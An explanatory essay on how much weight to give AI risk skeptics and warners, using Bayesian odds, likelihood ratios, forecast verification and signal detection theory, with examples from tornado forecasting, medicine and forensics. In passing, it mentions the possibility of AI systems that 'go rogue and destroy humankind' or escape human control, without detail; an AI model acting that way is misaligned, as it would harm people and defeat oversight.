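# How much weight to give AI risk skeptics and warners: likelihood ratios and track records

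## Doubters and warners whose verdict never changes

Much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is between warners, who say publicly that a technology is dangerous, and skeptics, who publicly doubt such warnings or the technical progress they assume. Some skeptics dismiss nearly every alarm about AI, and some warners raise nearly every one, including alarms about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss that AI causes. A listener who cannot check the technical arguments has to decide how much weight each speaker deserves. This is hard because someone who would say the same thing whatever the facts were can still be right most of the time. Meteorologists ran into this problem in the 1880s, when they began to grade tornado forecasts, and much of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

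### The rock

Scott Alexander's February 2022 post "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", on his blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the problem with a set of parables. A security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night. The cause is almost always the wind, so the guard stops checking, and is right 99.9% of the time. Alexander objects that a rock bearing the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" would do just as well. Another character, the skeptic, at first researches each strange claim before debunking it, but after a hundred debunkings she stops doing the research. She is quick to dismiss hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two drugs that people promoted against Covid-19, and she is right. But she condemns fluvoxamine, which Alexander thinks deserved better, in the same tone. A futurist who answers every technology company's press release with "No it won't" ends up with the best score in the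 field.

The parable closest to catastrophe concerns a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, whatever happened the year before. Honest volcanologists study the lava and occasionally report that it looks odd. Their rivals secretly consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident deniers, so when the volcano erupts after five hundred years, they are the only advisers she has left. At those odds, someone who always predicts no eruption, without ever looking at the volcano, has about a 96% chance of being right throughout a forty-year career (0.999 to the power of 40). The same prediction has about a 61% chance of holding for five centuries.

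Alexander thinks such experts do harm as well as waste money. A listener who already puts the chance of safety at 99.9% asks several of them, hears each claim to have further evidence, and moves to 99.999%. But the experts were only repeating the rule of thumb the listener started with, so the estimate should have stayed at 99.9%.

The same argument applies to warners. One who condemns every new technology will have condemned each one that later proves harmful, and will have a dated article to prove it. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found something similar among business and financial forecasters. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to show that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*,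 this is because people who overreact to signals make extreme predictions more often.

Suppose ten forecasters predict a crash every year, while ninety careful ones each have a one-in-five chance of foreseeing any given crash. When a crash comes, about 28 people will have predicted it, including the ten who always do. The perpetual alarmists are 10% of all the forecasters but about 36% of those who got the crash right. Denrell and Fang did not study warnings about dangerous technology, so applying their result to AI is an analogy, but the selection effect requires only a rare event and an audience that remembers correct predictions.

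### What else a guard is for

In *Rock is Strong*, his reply to Alexander, Zvi Mowshowitz mainly objects that the guard may be there for reasons other than detecting robbers. Unlike a rock, a visible guard deters robbers, reassures the staff, satisfies the insurance company and lets the owner show afterwards that the shop took precautions. Mowshowitz is also sympathetic to the doctor in Alexander's essay who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Over forty years she might see 160,000 patients and miss three cancers, one of them untreatable, while sparing many healthy people needless tests.

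Mowshowitz also doubts the 99.9% figure. If the skeptic's mistake about fluvoxamine is her only one, she must have written a thousand columns, which would take about ten years at two a week. He is not sure she would be right even 90% of the time on claims as open as those about Covid treatments were. Claims about perpetual motion machines are easier to judge because physics rules them out. The futurist's rule that "nothing ever changes" is a poor guide because countries do fall into dictatorship and cryptocurrency did become large. Mowshowitz expects the first such surprise to ruin the futurist's Brier score.

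That last point depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the penalty for a single miss can't exceed 1. If one of a thousand possible events happens, Alexander's futurist, who gives each 0%, scores 0.001. A forecaster who gives each the true rate of 0.1% scores 0.000999, which is hardly better. A logarithmic score would give the futurist an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that happened.

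The reply justifies employing the guard, but it is much less help to someone who hears a noise and wants to know whether it was a robber, because a guard who always answers "the wind" gives them no information. Similarly, an AI skeptic may calm a panicky public, and a warner may push companies into useful precautions. Both effects could be worth having even if neither speaker's verdict is evidence about the danger.

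Two of Mowshowitz's points do bear on evidence, though. First, a real guard, unlike a rock, would react to the sound of smashing glass, so his silence on a given night carries some information, if only about the loudest kinds of burglary. Second, good debunkers are valuable because they explain. The magician James Randi could work out how a trick was done, and anyone can check that sort of explanation, however predictable its author. When someone's verdict never changes, that is a reason to discount the verdict, but it doesn't refute an argument that comes with it.

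Mowshowitz also suggests that the queen occasionally dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano and see what reports come back. He grants that the calculation is very different when the hurricane or the volcano stands for something that could kill everyone, such as unsafe artificial general intelligence.

### Accuracy and discrimination

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, set out his results in the form that forecasters now use:

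| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The terms that matter for judging warners and skeptics all come from this table, with "real danger" in place of "tornado" and "harmless case" in place of "no tornado". The definitions follow JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain.

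- The base rate is how often cases of a given kind prove dangerous: 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%.
- The hit rate is the share of real dangers that a source warned about: 28 out of 51, or 55%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a source warned about: 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. It differs from the share of warnings that came to nothing, which was 72% for Finley.
- Discrimination is the degree to which a source's verdicts differ between real dangers and harmless cases.
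- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It applies only to sources who state probabilities, which Finley did not.

Finley reported that 96.6% of his tornado forecasts were correct overall. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without studying the weather, would have scored higher, at 98.2%.

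Murphy recounts that the logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure the same year, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley scores 0.523. The rock scores 0 because both its rates are zero. A forecaster who predicted a tornado every time would have caught all 51, but would also score 0, because both rates would be 100%. This constant warner would have been only 1.8% accurate, far below the rock, yet the two are equally uninformative. Their accuracy depends entirely on the base rate. If tornadoes had struck on nine occasions out of ten, the constant warner would have been 90% accurate and the rock 10%, and both would still have scored 0.

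A hit rate or a false alarm rate is worth little on its own, because a source can change either one by moving its warning threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before it warns. It can raise its hit rate by warning more often, or lower its false alarm rate by warning less often. The two rates together determine how far a warning should shift a listener's belief under Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

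A forecaster can also be well calibrated without discriminating between cases, or the reverse. Someone who had announced a 1.8% chance of a tornado for every district and every period would have been perfectly calibrated over Finley's season, but nobody could have used the forecasts to tell where or when a tornado was more likely. Now suppose a warner puts the risk at 90% for technologies that turn out dangerous and at 60% for those that turn out harmless. Those numbers are far too high if most technologies are harmless, but they are higher for the dangerous ones, so a listener who knows the habit can scale them down and still distinguish the two groups. Rescaling would not make the constant 1.8% useful in this way, because it is the same for every case.

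A verdict that varies can also be uninformative. Murphy reproduces the meteorologist Wladimir Köppen's comparison of two sets of temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Cold weather followed 50% of the month-ahead forecasts of "warm" and 54% of those of "cold", so these forecasts gave almost no information about whether it would be cold. With daily forecasts, cold weather followed 8% of the "warm" predictions and 95% of the "cold" ones. A commentator who praises some AI systems and condemns others may look more open-minded than the rock and still be about as uninformative as the month-ahead forecasts.

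### Three claims about AI

Finley's table works because every entry in it answers the same question. Talk of "AI skeptics" usually runs together at least three.

| Subject | Skeptic's claim | Warner's claim | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | AI will stop improving, or present methods will not get much further | AI will soon be far more capable | What new systems can do |
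| Company finances | AI companies will fail | AI companies will prosper and keep paying for bigger systems | Revenue, profits, bankruptcies |
| Catastrophe | AI will not cause one | AI will cause one, or may well do so | The event, or its long absence |

A quarrel in December 2024 shows how easily they merge. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton set people who think AI "is fake and sucks" against people who think it is "real and dangerous". "Real" belongs in the first row of the table and "dangerous" in the third, so Newton's two camps leave out anyone who accepts one and rejects the other. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, read Newton as calling the first camp immune to evidence, which is the same criticism Alexander makes of the rock. Karpf himself thinks that AI is real and the hype around it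 is manufactured, a view that fits neither camp. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a main target of Newton's piece, protested that Newton had reduced him to a stereotype.

Benjamin Riley, who counts himself an AI skeptic, answered Newton with a much longer list of groups in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. One group consists of cognitive scientists who doubted at the time that feeding language models more data and computing power would produce general intelligence, though many of them expected progress by other routes. Another attacks the business model of generative AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton represent a group that regards AI as powerful and sometimes harmful but does not expect it to kill everyone. Riley also includes Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender,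 though they are warners about the power of AI and of the companies promoting it, which they consider dangerous. Marcus appears in several groups because he plays down extinction and stresses present harms. The Last Invention's podcast episode *The AI Skeptics* (2026) describes only three camps: those who see AI as a con, those who think it is on the wrong technical path, and those who see it as a normal technology that institutions will adopt slowly.

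The commentator Ed Zitron holds two of these positions at once. In a passage reprinted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026), Nick Heer identifies two main themes in Zitron's articles, the economic case for AI and its usefulness, which need different tests. Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in a November 2024 talk, and Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* compares that remark with Meta's accounts. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit from $47 billion to $83 billion. This is strong evidence against Zitron's claim about Meta's health. It is little evidence about how good AI systems will become, since Meta could earn the money from advertising, and no evidence about whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe.

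Warners' claims about progress and danger merge in the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an employee of the AI company Anthropic who watches systems beat the most optimistic benchmarks by day, and in the evenings discusses with friends how AI could cure cancer or "go rogue and destroy humankind". What the employee sees at work is good evidence about progress. The conclusion that AI will destroy humankind requires further premises about what such systems would try to do and whether people could stop them, and benchmark results don't establish those premises. A warner who foresaw the progress deserves credit for that forecast, but not for the further premises.

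The claims are partly connected. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the catastrophes that require much more capable systems would become less likely, so a skeptic who was right about progress would also have a good argument about safety. Rapid progress is weaker evidence of danger, because it removes that argument but leaves others, such as the possibility that engineers can keep very capable systems under control. Claims about finances are even less connected to the others. An AI company could go bankrupt because its rivals sell equally good systems for less, and the systems would go on improving.

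Scoring all the claims together also distorts the track record. JWGFVR warns that pooling unlike forecasts can hide differences in performance and bias the result toward the most common kind of case. In AI commentary, claims about products and earnings can be checked every few months, while claims about catastrophe almost never can. A skeptic's or warner's overall percentage will therefore depend almost entirely on claims about products and earnings, however much the audience cares about catastrophe.

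It is still reasonable to let a person's record on one subject affect how much we trust them on another. A commentator who keeps calling a company moribund through years of rising profits has shown how they treat unwelcome facts, and a listener may fairly remember that when the subject turns to safety. The same holds for a warner who keeps predicting disasters for dates that pass without one. But such a record is only a reason to give that person's word less weight, and discounting a skeptic's reassurance does not add weight to the warning.

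## How much a warning or a dismissal should move belief

Odds are the easiest way to work out how far a source's verdict should shift a listener's belief. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

### The odds rule

Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the source warns", and read P(D | W) as the probability of D given W. Bayes' theorem then gives two equations:

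P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) ÷ P(W)

P(not D | W) = P(W | not D) × P(not D) ÷ P(W)

Dividing one by the other cancels P(W) and leaves a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what the listener believed before the source spoke, and the posterior odds what the listener should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the statement is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger is not real. For a warning, those two probabilities are the hit rate and the false alarm rate. For a dismissal, they are whatever remains of each, provided that the source always either warns or dismisses:

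- ratio for a warning = hit rate ÷ false alarm rate
- ratio for a dismissal = (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

A ratio above 1 raises the probability of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. If the source often says nothing, the listener needs to know separately how often it dismisses real dangers and how often it dismisses harmless cases.

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts provide a check on the likelihood ratio calculation. His hit rate was 55% and his false alarm rate was 2.6%, so his warnings had a likelihood ratio of about 21. That raises the probability of a tornado from the base rate of 1.8% to 28%, which matches his record, since a tornado followed 28 of his 100 warnings.

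Suppose a listener thinks that 5% of new technologies of some kind are dangerous, and that a source warns about 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, which raises the odds of danger from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24%. A dismissal has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44, which lowers the probability from 5% to about 2.3%.

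Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such technologies, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The source warns about 30 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones, so 30 of its 125 warnings (24%) are correct. It dismisses the other 875, of which 20 (2.3%) are dangerous.

A source that warns 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.9 for a warning and 0.1 ÷ 0.1 for a dismissal. Both are 1, so the listener's belief in the danger stays at 5% whatever this source says.

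### Why the possible changes must balance

Before the source with the 60% hit rate speaks, the listener can work out what to expect. There is a 12.5% chance of a warning, which would raise the estimate by 19 percentage points, and an 87.5% chance of a dismissal, which would lower it by about 2.7 points. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel, and the average of the two possible posteriors is the original 5%:

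0.125 × 24% + 0.875 × 2.3% = 5%

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent warner about AI catastrophe, named the general law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A listener's average belief after seeing the evidence, taken over everything the evidence might turn out to be, must equal the belief beforehand. The proof takes one line, because the danger is real either together with a warning or together with a dismissal:

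P(D) = P(D | W) × P(W) + P(D | not W) × P(not W)

Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking the law comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches in seventeenth-century Germany. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. People reason similarly about AI companies when they treat a company's warning about its own system as a confession and its reassurance as a cover-up. If one of those statements raises the probability of danger, the other has to lower it. A listener who thinks the company would say the same thing whether or not the system was dangerous should give both statements a likelihood ratio of 1.

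The law also has a consequence for people whose verdict almost never changes. The table uses invented rates and the same 5% prior.

| Source | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating source | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| Constant warner | 90% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Near-constant warner with some discrimination | 99% | 90% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
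| Near-constant skeptic with some discrimination | 10% | 1% | 34% | 4.6% |

When someone warns about nearly every AI system, another warning should barely change a listener's belief, but a rare statement that a system is harmless should be very reassuring. Similarly, when someone dismisses nearly every risk, another dismissal should change belief little, while a rare warning should change it a lot. In both cases, the exception is informative only if it is related to the facts.

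### When the listener does not know how reliable the source is

Listeners rarely know a source's rates, and often have little evidence besides what the source has just said. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled this situation for scientific instruments, and philosophers now use the same model for witnesses. In the model, the listener does not know whether the source is reliable and always reports the truth, or is an unreliable "randomizer" that gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is.

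Let *h* be the listener's prior probability that the danger is real, *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomizer warns. A reliable source warns only when the danger is real, and a randomizer warns with probability *a* in every case, so from the listener's point of view:

- hit rate = *r* + *a*(1 − *r*)
- false alarm rate = *a*(1 − *r*)
- probability that the source is reliable, after a warning = *hr* ÷ (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

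In this example, the danger again has a 5% chance of being real. The source is equally likely to be reliable or a randomizer, and a randomizer warns half the time. In 2,000 such situations, the 1,000 reliable sources issue 50 warnings, all correct. The 1,000 randomizers issue 500 warnings, of which 25 happen to be correct. A listener who hears a warning should therefore put the chance of danger at 75 out of 550, or 13.6%, and lower the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 50 out of 550, or 9%.

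So a single implausible report raises belief in the danger and lowers trust in the person who reported it. A dismissal lowers the probability of the danger to 1.7% and raises trust in the source to 66%.

A warning lowers trust in the speaker whenever *h*, the probability of the danger, is smaller than *a*, the probability that somebody who knows nothing about it would warn. The effect of a warning therefore depends heavily on what the listener thinks an ignorant speaker would say. In this example, the listener starts with 50% trust and a 5% probability of danger. If an ignorant speaker would warn at random only 2% of the time, a warning raises trust to 71% and the probability of danger to 73%. If the listener suspects a perpetual alarmist, who would warn 90% of the time regardless of the danger, a warning lowers trust to 5% and raises the probability of danger to only 10%.

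Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge a speaker's reliability by what the speaker claims. In one experiment, 131 participants rated a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after learning the speaker's claim. Unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered the rating by about 1.1 points, and expected claims raised it by about 0.45. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims again raised the rating, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2 points, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect.

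### The lone warner who is right

This way of assigning trust penalizes a reliable source who discovers a real but improbable danger. The source has to warn, and in the example the warning cuts the listener's trust from 50% to 9%. An uninformed person who happens to dismiss the danger gains trust. If the warner later raises an unrelated danger with a 5% prior, the listener's belief in it will rise only to 5.9%, compared with 13.6% after the first warning.

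The listener is right to trust the warner less. Of the 550 people who would have issued that first warning, 500 were guessing and 50 knew, and the listener can't tell them apart from the warning alone. As a result, the listener also loses trust in the 50 who knew. This loss of trust should be temporary. If the danger turns out to be real, the listener should raise trust in the warner to 67%, above where it started, because reliable sources gave 50 of the 75 correct warnings. A listener who remembers losing trust in the warner but forgets why will never make that correction.

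*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) identifies a related error. After a warning, the listener's beliefs about the danger and about the source are linked, since the source is more likely to be reliable if the danger is real. A listener who updates both probabilities but then treats them as independent will misjudge the next report. Suppose the source repeats the warning, and an unreliable source would pick its report at random each time. The probability of danger after two warnings should be 20.8%, but a listener who ignores the link gets 15.9%. That listener's estimate also depends on the order in which reports arrive, which it should not.

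The assumption that an unreliable source decides afresh each time what to say is doubtful for people. A commentator who has publicly called AI dangerous will probably say so again next month whether or not it is true. The repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should stay at 13.6%. With the same numbers, a warning from a second person who reached the same conclusion independently raises the probability of danger to 32% and trust in the first warner from 9% to 21%. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes how several independent witnesses to something odd can be more convincing than witnesses to something ordinary, but this does not help a lone warner.

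It would be better to judge sources by outcomes than by how plausible they sound. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each heard ten reports from one source, with 1,000 runs for every combination of source accuracy and base rate. When listeners started out knowing nothing about the base rate, those who adjusted their trust based on how plausible the reports were ended up about as accurate as those who never adjusted it. Knowing the base rate helped in some conditions. But when the base rate was extreme, as it is for a rare danger, the listeners who adjusted their trust almost ignored the reports. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the two leading models of trust solves the problem of how far to trust a source when there is no record of past predictions to check.

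Bovens and Hartmann's model also oversimplifies real speakers. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticizes it for treating unreliable sources as randomizers. Its reliable sources are just as unrealistic because they never err, so one proven false alarm would reduce trust in a speaker to zero.

The model also does not allow for a source that is worse than random. Collins and colleagues found that participants believed a claim less after hearing it from someone they considered unreliable, such as a drug addict giving medical advice. That response is reasonable only if the likelihood ratio is below 1, meaning that the speaker endorses false claims more readily than true ones. An AI skeptic who feels safer each time a certain person warns of danger is assuming that this person warns more often about harmless systems than about dangerous ones. A record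 of constant warnings is not enough evidence for that assumption, because it only brings the ratio down to 1.

### Why an expert's ratio is not automatically the listener's

Some experts state a likelihood ratio themselves. Forensic scientists, for example, may tell a court how much more probable their findings are if a fingerprint came from the suspect than if it came from someone else. Many forensic scholars favour this practice because the expert assesses only the findings, while the jury, which has heard the rest of the case, supplies the prior odds. On this view, the jury multiplies its odds by the expert's number. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) quotes two scholars who would have the expert say "my evidence multiplies the odds X times".

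Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), object that this mixes two people's probabilities, whereas Bayes' theorem connects one person's prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds. A juror who hears the expert's number should ask how probable it was that the expert would announce it if the print is the suspect's, and how probable if it is not. The answer depends on how the expert performs, which the juror cannot tell from the number.

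*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) gives an example in which Alice, a layperson, hears Bert, a fingerprint examiner, declare an "identification". She knows nothing about his past performance and assumes only that his conclusions have some connection with the truth. Averaging over all the rates that fit this assumption, she puts the chance of hearing "identification" at 8/15 if the prints come from the same finger and 2/15 if they don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

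Alice then sees test results in which examiners declared an identification in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. The observed rates alone would give a likelihood ratio of about 418, but she raises hers only to 358 because the tests were finite. In another version, Bert presents no test results but announces that his own ratio is a billion. Alice's ratio for that announcement is about 2.

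Lund and Iyer describe Alice's starting assumptions as placeholders, so another careful juror could start with numbers other than 4 or 2. But evidence of Bert's performance changes her ratio far more than the strength of his language does. Performance data can also show that a neutral-sounding answer is evidence for one side. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 1% of comparisons when the same gun had fired both cartridges and about 34% when different guns had. The ratio for "inconclusive" is about 1/33, which is considerable evidence that the guns were different.

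Two experts can also disagree without either making an error. A NIST news release about Lund and Iyer's earlier work gives the example of two experts who reason correctly from different statistical approaches and background knowledge but reach likelihood ratios of 50 and 500, which a juror cannot both adopt. In the same release, the forensic scientist Christophe Champod replies that statistical purity matters less than transparency, meaning that the expert should tell the jury where the data come from and why he judges them as he does. His reply does not answer the logical objection, but it leads to similar advice, since Lund and Iyer also want the jury to see the data.

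In the debate about AI, experts more often give probabilities than likelihood ratios, and probabilities are even harder for a listener to use. An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% has already combined the evidence with a personal prior. A listener who multiplied prior odds by that figure, or simply adopted it, would take on the researcher's prior along with the evidence. The figure is useful as evidence only to the extent that this researcher would have been less likely to give it if AI were safe. Fingerprint examiners can point to thousands of test comparisons with known answers, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophe, and it is difficult to estimate rates from a few loosely similar cases. Until a listener has another way to estimate them, even a very confident announcement should have a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1.

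### Whether the speaker still matters once the arguments are known

All these calculations treat the speaker's verdict as the evidence. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) raises a natural objection, that the listener should forget about the speaker and examine the argument. It uses two pairs of imaginary speakers. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a teenage delinquent, each make a surprising statement about rocks without giving any reasons. Arthur, the listener, assigns a 90% probability to Barry's statement and 10% to Charles's. Then David and Ernie each make a surprising statement about physics. David explains his reasoning in detail and gives references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith.

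With Barry and Charles, Arthur has only the speaker's standing to go on. With David and Ernie he has the arguments, and once he has taken them fully into account, learning which man is the famous physicist should tell him very little more. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the truth affects which good arguments exist, and the arguments affect what experts believe. If the truth influences the expert only through the argument, a listener who already knows how good the argument is gains nothing from the expert's agreement:

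P(D | argument, verdict) = P(D | argument)

An expert who has seen this argument is equally likely to endorse it whether or not the danger is real, so the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1. For the same reason, a perpetual warner's false alarms do not count against a proof that the listener can check line by line.

The conclusion depends on the listener being able to judge the argument, and Yudkowsky accepts that people often can't. They may lack the background or the time, and a better-informed expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument omits. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a layperson in this position can do when two experts disagree. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which belong to the experts' field and which the layperson cannot verify, from exoteric ones, which the layperson may be able to check. A statement can be esoteric because its vocabulary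 is unfamiliar, or because the listener understands every word but still can't tell whether it is true.

The case for AI catastrophe includes claims that anyone can check, such as whether a company published a certain test result or whether a survey of researchers contains the figure that a warner quotes. It also includes claims that take expertise to judge, such as whether behaviour in that test is evidence about much more capable systems, and skeptics and warners with technical training disagree about these. Goldman points out that a layperson also has trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that a specialist would raise. Hearing the argument therefore doesn't make the speaker irrelevant, because the listener must still rely on somebody for the steps between the evidence and the conclusion.

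But a listener may need to rely on the speaker for only part of an argument. Suppose someone follows all of a warner's argument except one technical premise, which they give a 30% chance of being true. They would put the danger at 40% if the premise were true and at 2% if it were false, so they start at 13.4%. If the warner's record on similar technical questions justifies a likelihood ratio of 3.5, the warner's assertion raises the probability of the premise to 60% and of the danger to 24.8%. This ratio compares how often the warner asserts such premises when they are true with how often the warner does so when they are false, so the warner's general habit of sounding alarmed does not affect it.

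Goldman argues that a layperson who can't assess experts' arguments can also learn something from watching them debate. If one expert answers each of the other's points, and the other never answers in return, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the listener lacks the expert's reasons but has separate grounds for thinking they are good. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since debaters and coached witnesses can acquire both. This seriously limits what a layperson can learn from public debates about AI, where the best-known skeptics and warners have had years of practice at sounding well prepared.

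Goldman's other sources of evidence are the agreement of further experts (which, he proves, adds nothing when they just follow one another), credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an expert's statements keep turning out to be true, a layperson can conclude, without learning how the calculations work, that the expert knows something. Laypeople can eventually check forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do next year in the same way, but nobody could confirm a prediction of human extinction after it came true.

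## Why many false alarms can come from a good warner

When real dangers are rare, even a source that is very good at telling them apart from harmless cases can give many false alarms, especially if it speaks up on weak evidence. It might warn 22 times when only one of the dangers is real. Anyone who checks that track record will probably notice the false alarms first, and they can make it seem reasonable to stop listening.

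### Separating skill from readiness to warn

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a source tells dangerous cases from harmless ones (its discrimination) and how much evidence it needs before it warns (its threshold). The theory places the evidence about each case on a scale, where dangerous cases tend to fall higher than harmless ones but the two groups overlap.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a simplified test for glaucoma, in which healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes have readings from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the cutoff to 20 catches more disease but alarms more healthy patients. No cutoff avoids both errors, because a reading between 10 and 40 can come from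 either kind of eye.

The cutoff is the doctor's warning threshold, while discrimination depends on how much the two groups overlap. If the readings in each group follow bell curves of the same width, the usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = (average for dangerous cases − average for harmless cases) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread within each group. A d′ of 0 means the groups overlap completely. An observer can calculate d′ from a source's record alone, as z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.64.

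The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a source's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. A source moves along its curve when it changes its threshold and to a higher curve when it gets better evidence. Sources that can't tell dangerous cases from harmless ones lie on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, with a source that never warns at one end and one that always warns at the other. The area under the curve is the chance that a source, given one dangerous case and one harmless case, will rate the dangerous one higher. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect discrimination.

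Swets and colleagues also give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer is above 5% might catch 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. With a 2% threshold, the figures might be 95% and 50%. d′ is about 1.68 for the first record and 1.64 for the second, so the same radiologist could have produced both, even though the second looks much worse to anyone who counts only false alarms.

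### Twenty-one false alarms for each true one

Suppose a warner has a 95% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate, which gives a d′ of about 2.49, well above the radiologist's. Suppose only 1% of cases are dangerous. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the warner catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 are harmless, and the warner raises false alarms on 1,980 of them, or about 21 for each true alarm.

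This warner is right about 80% of the time and the silent rock 99% of the time, but the rock provides no information, so it leaves the probability of danger at 1%. A warning from the warner multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, which raises the probability from 1% to 4.6%. When the warner says a case is harmless, the probability falls to about 0.06%.

Counting false alarms per true alarm can even rank two sources in the wrong order. In the same 10,000 cases, a skeptic who rarely warns, with a 10% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, would raise 99 false alarms and 10 true ones. That is only about ten false alarms per true one, but the skeptic misses 90 of the 100 dangers and has a d′ of only about 1.04.

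### When a warning is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability of danger in light of the evidence, *C* the cost of a false alarm compared with correctly staying quiet, and *M* the cost of a miss compared with correctly warning. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and staying quiet has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The source should therefore warn when:

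*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *M* gives the rule in terms of odds:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *C* ÷ *M*

In words, a source should warn when the odds of danger exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as costly, it should warn at any odds better than 1 to 100. Since the odds of danger are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, the evidence is strong enough when:

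likelihood ratio > (*C* ÷ *M*) ÷ prior odds

Weaker evidence therefore justifies a warning when the danger is common or a miss would be very harmful. The table shows the best threshold for the warner with a d′ of 2.49 at three levels of harm from a miss, keeping the 1% base rate.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after a dismissal |
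|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 56% | 1% | 1.8 | 36% | 0.4% |
| 270 times | 95% | 20% | 21 | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 times | 99.9% | 73% | 72 | 1.4% | 0.004% |

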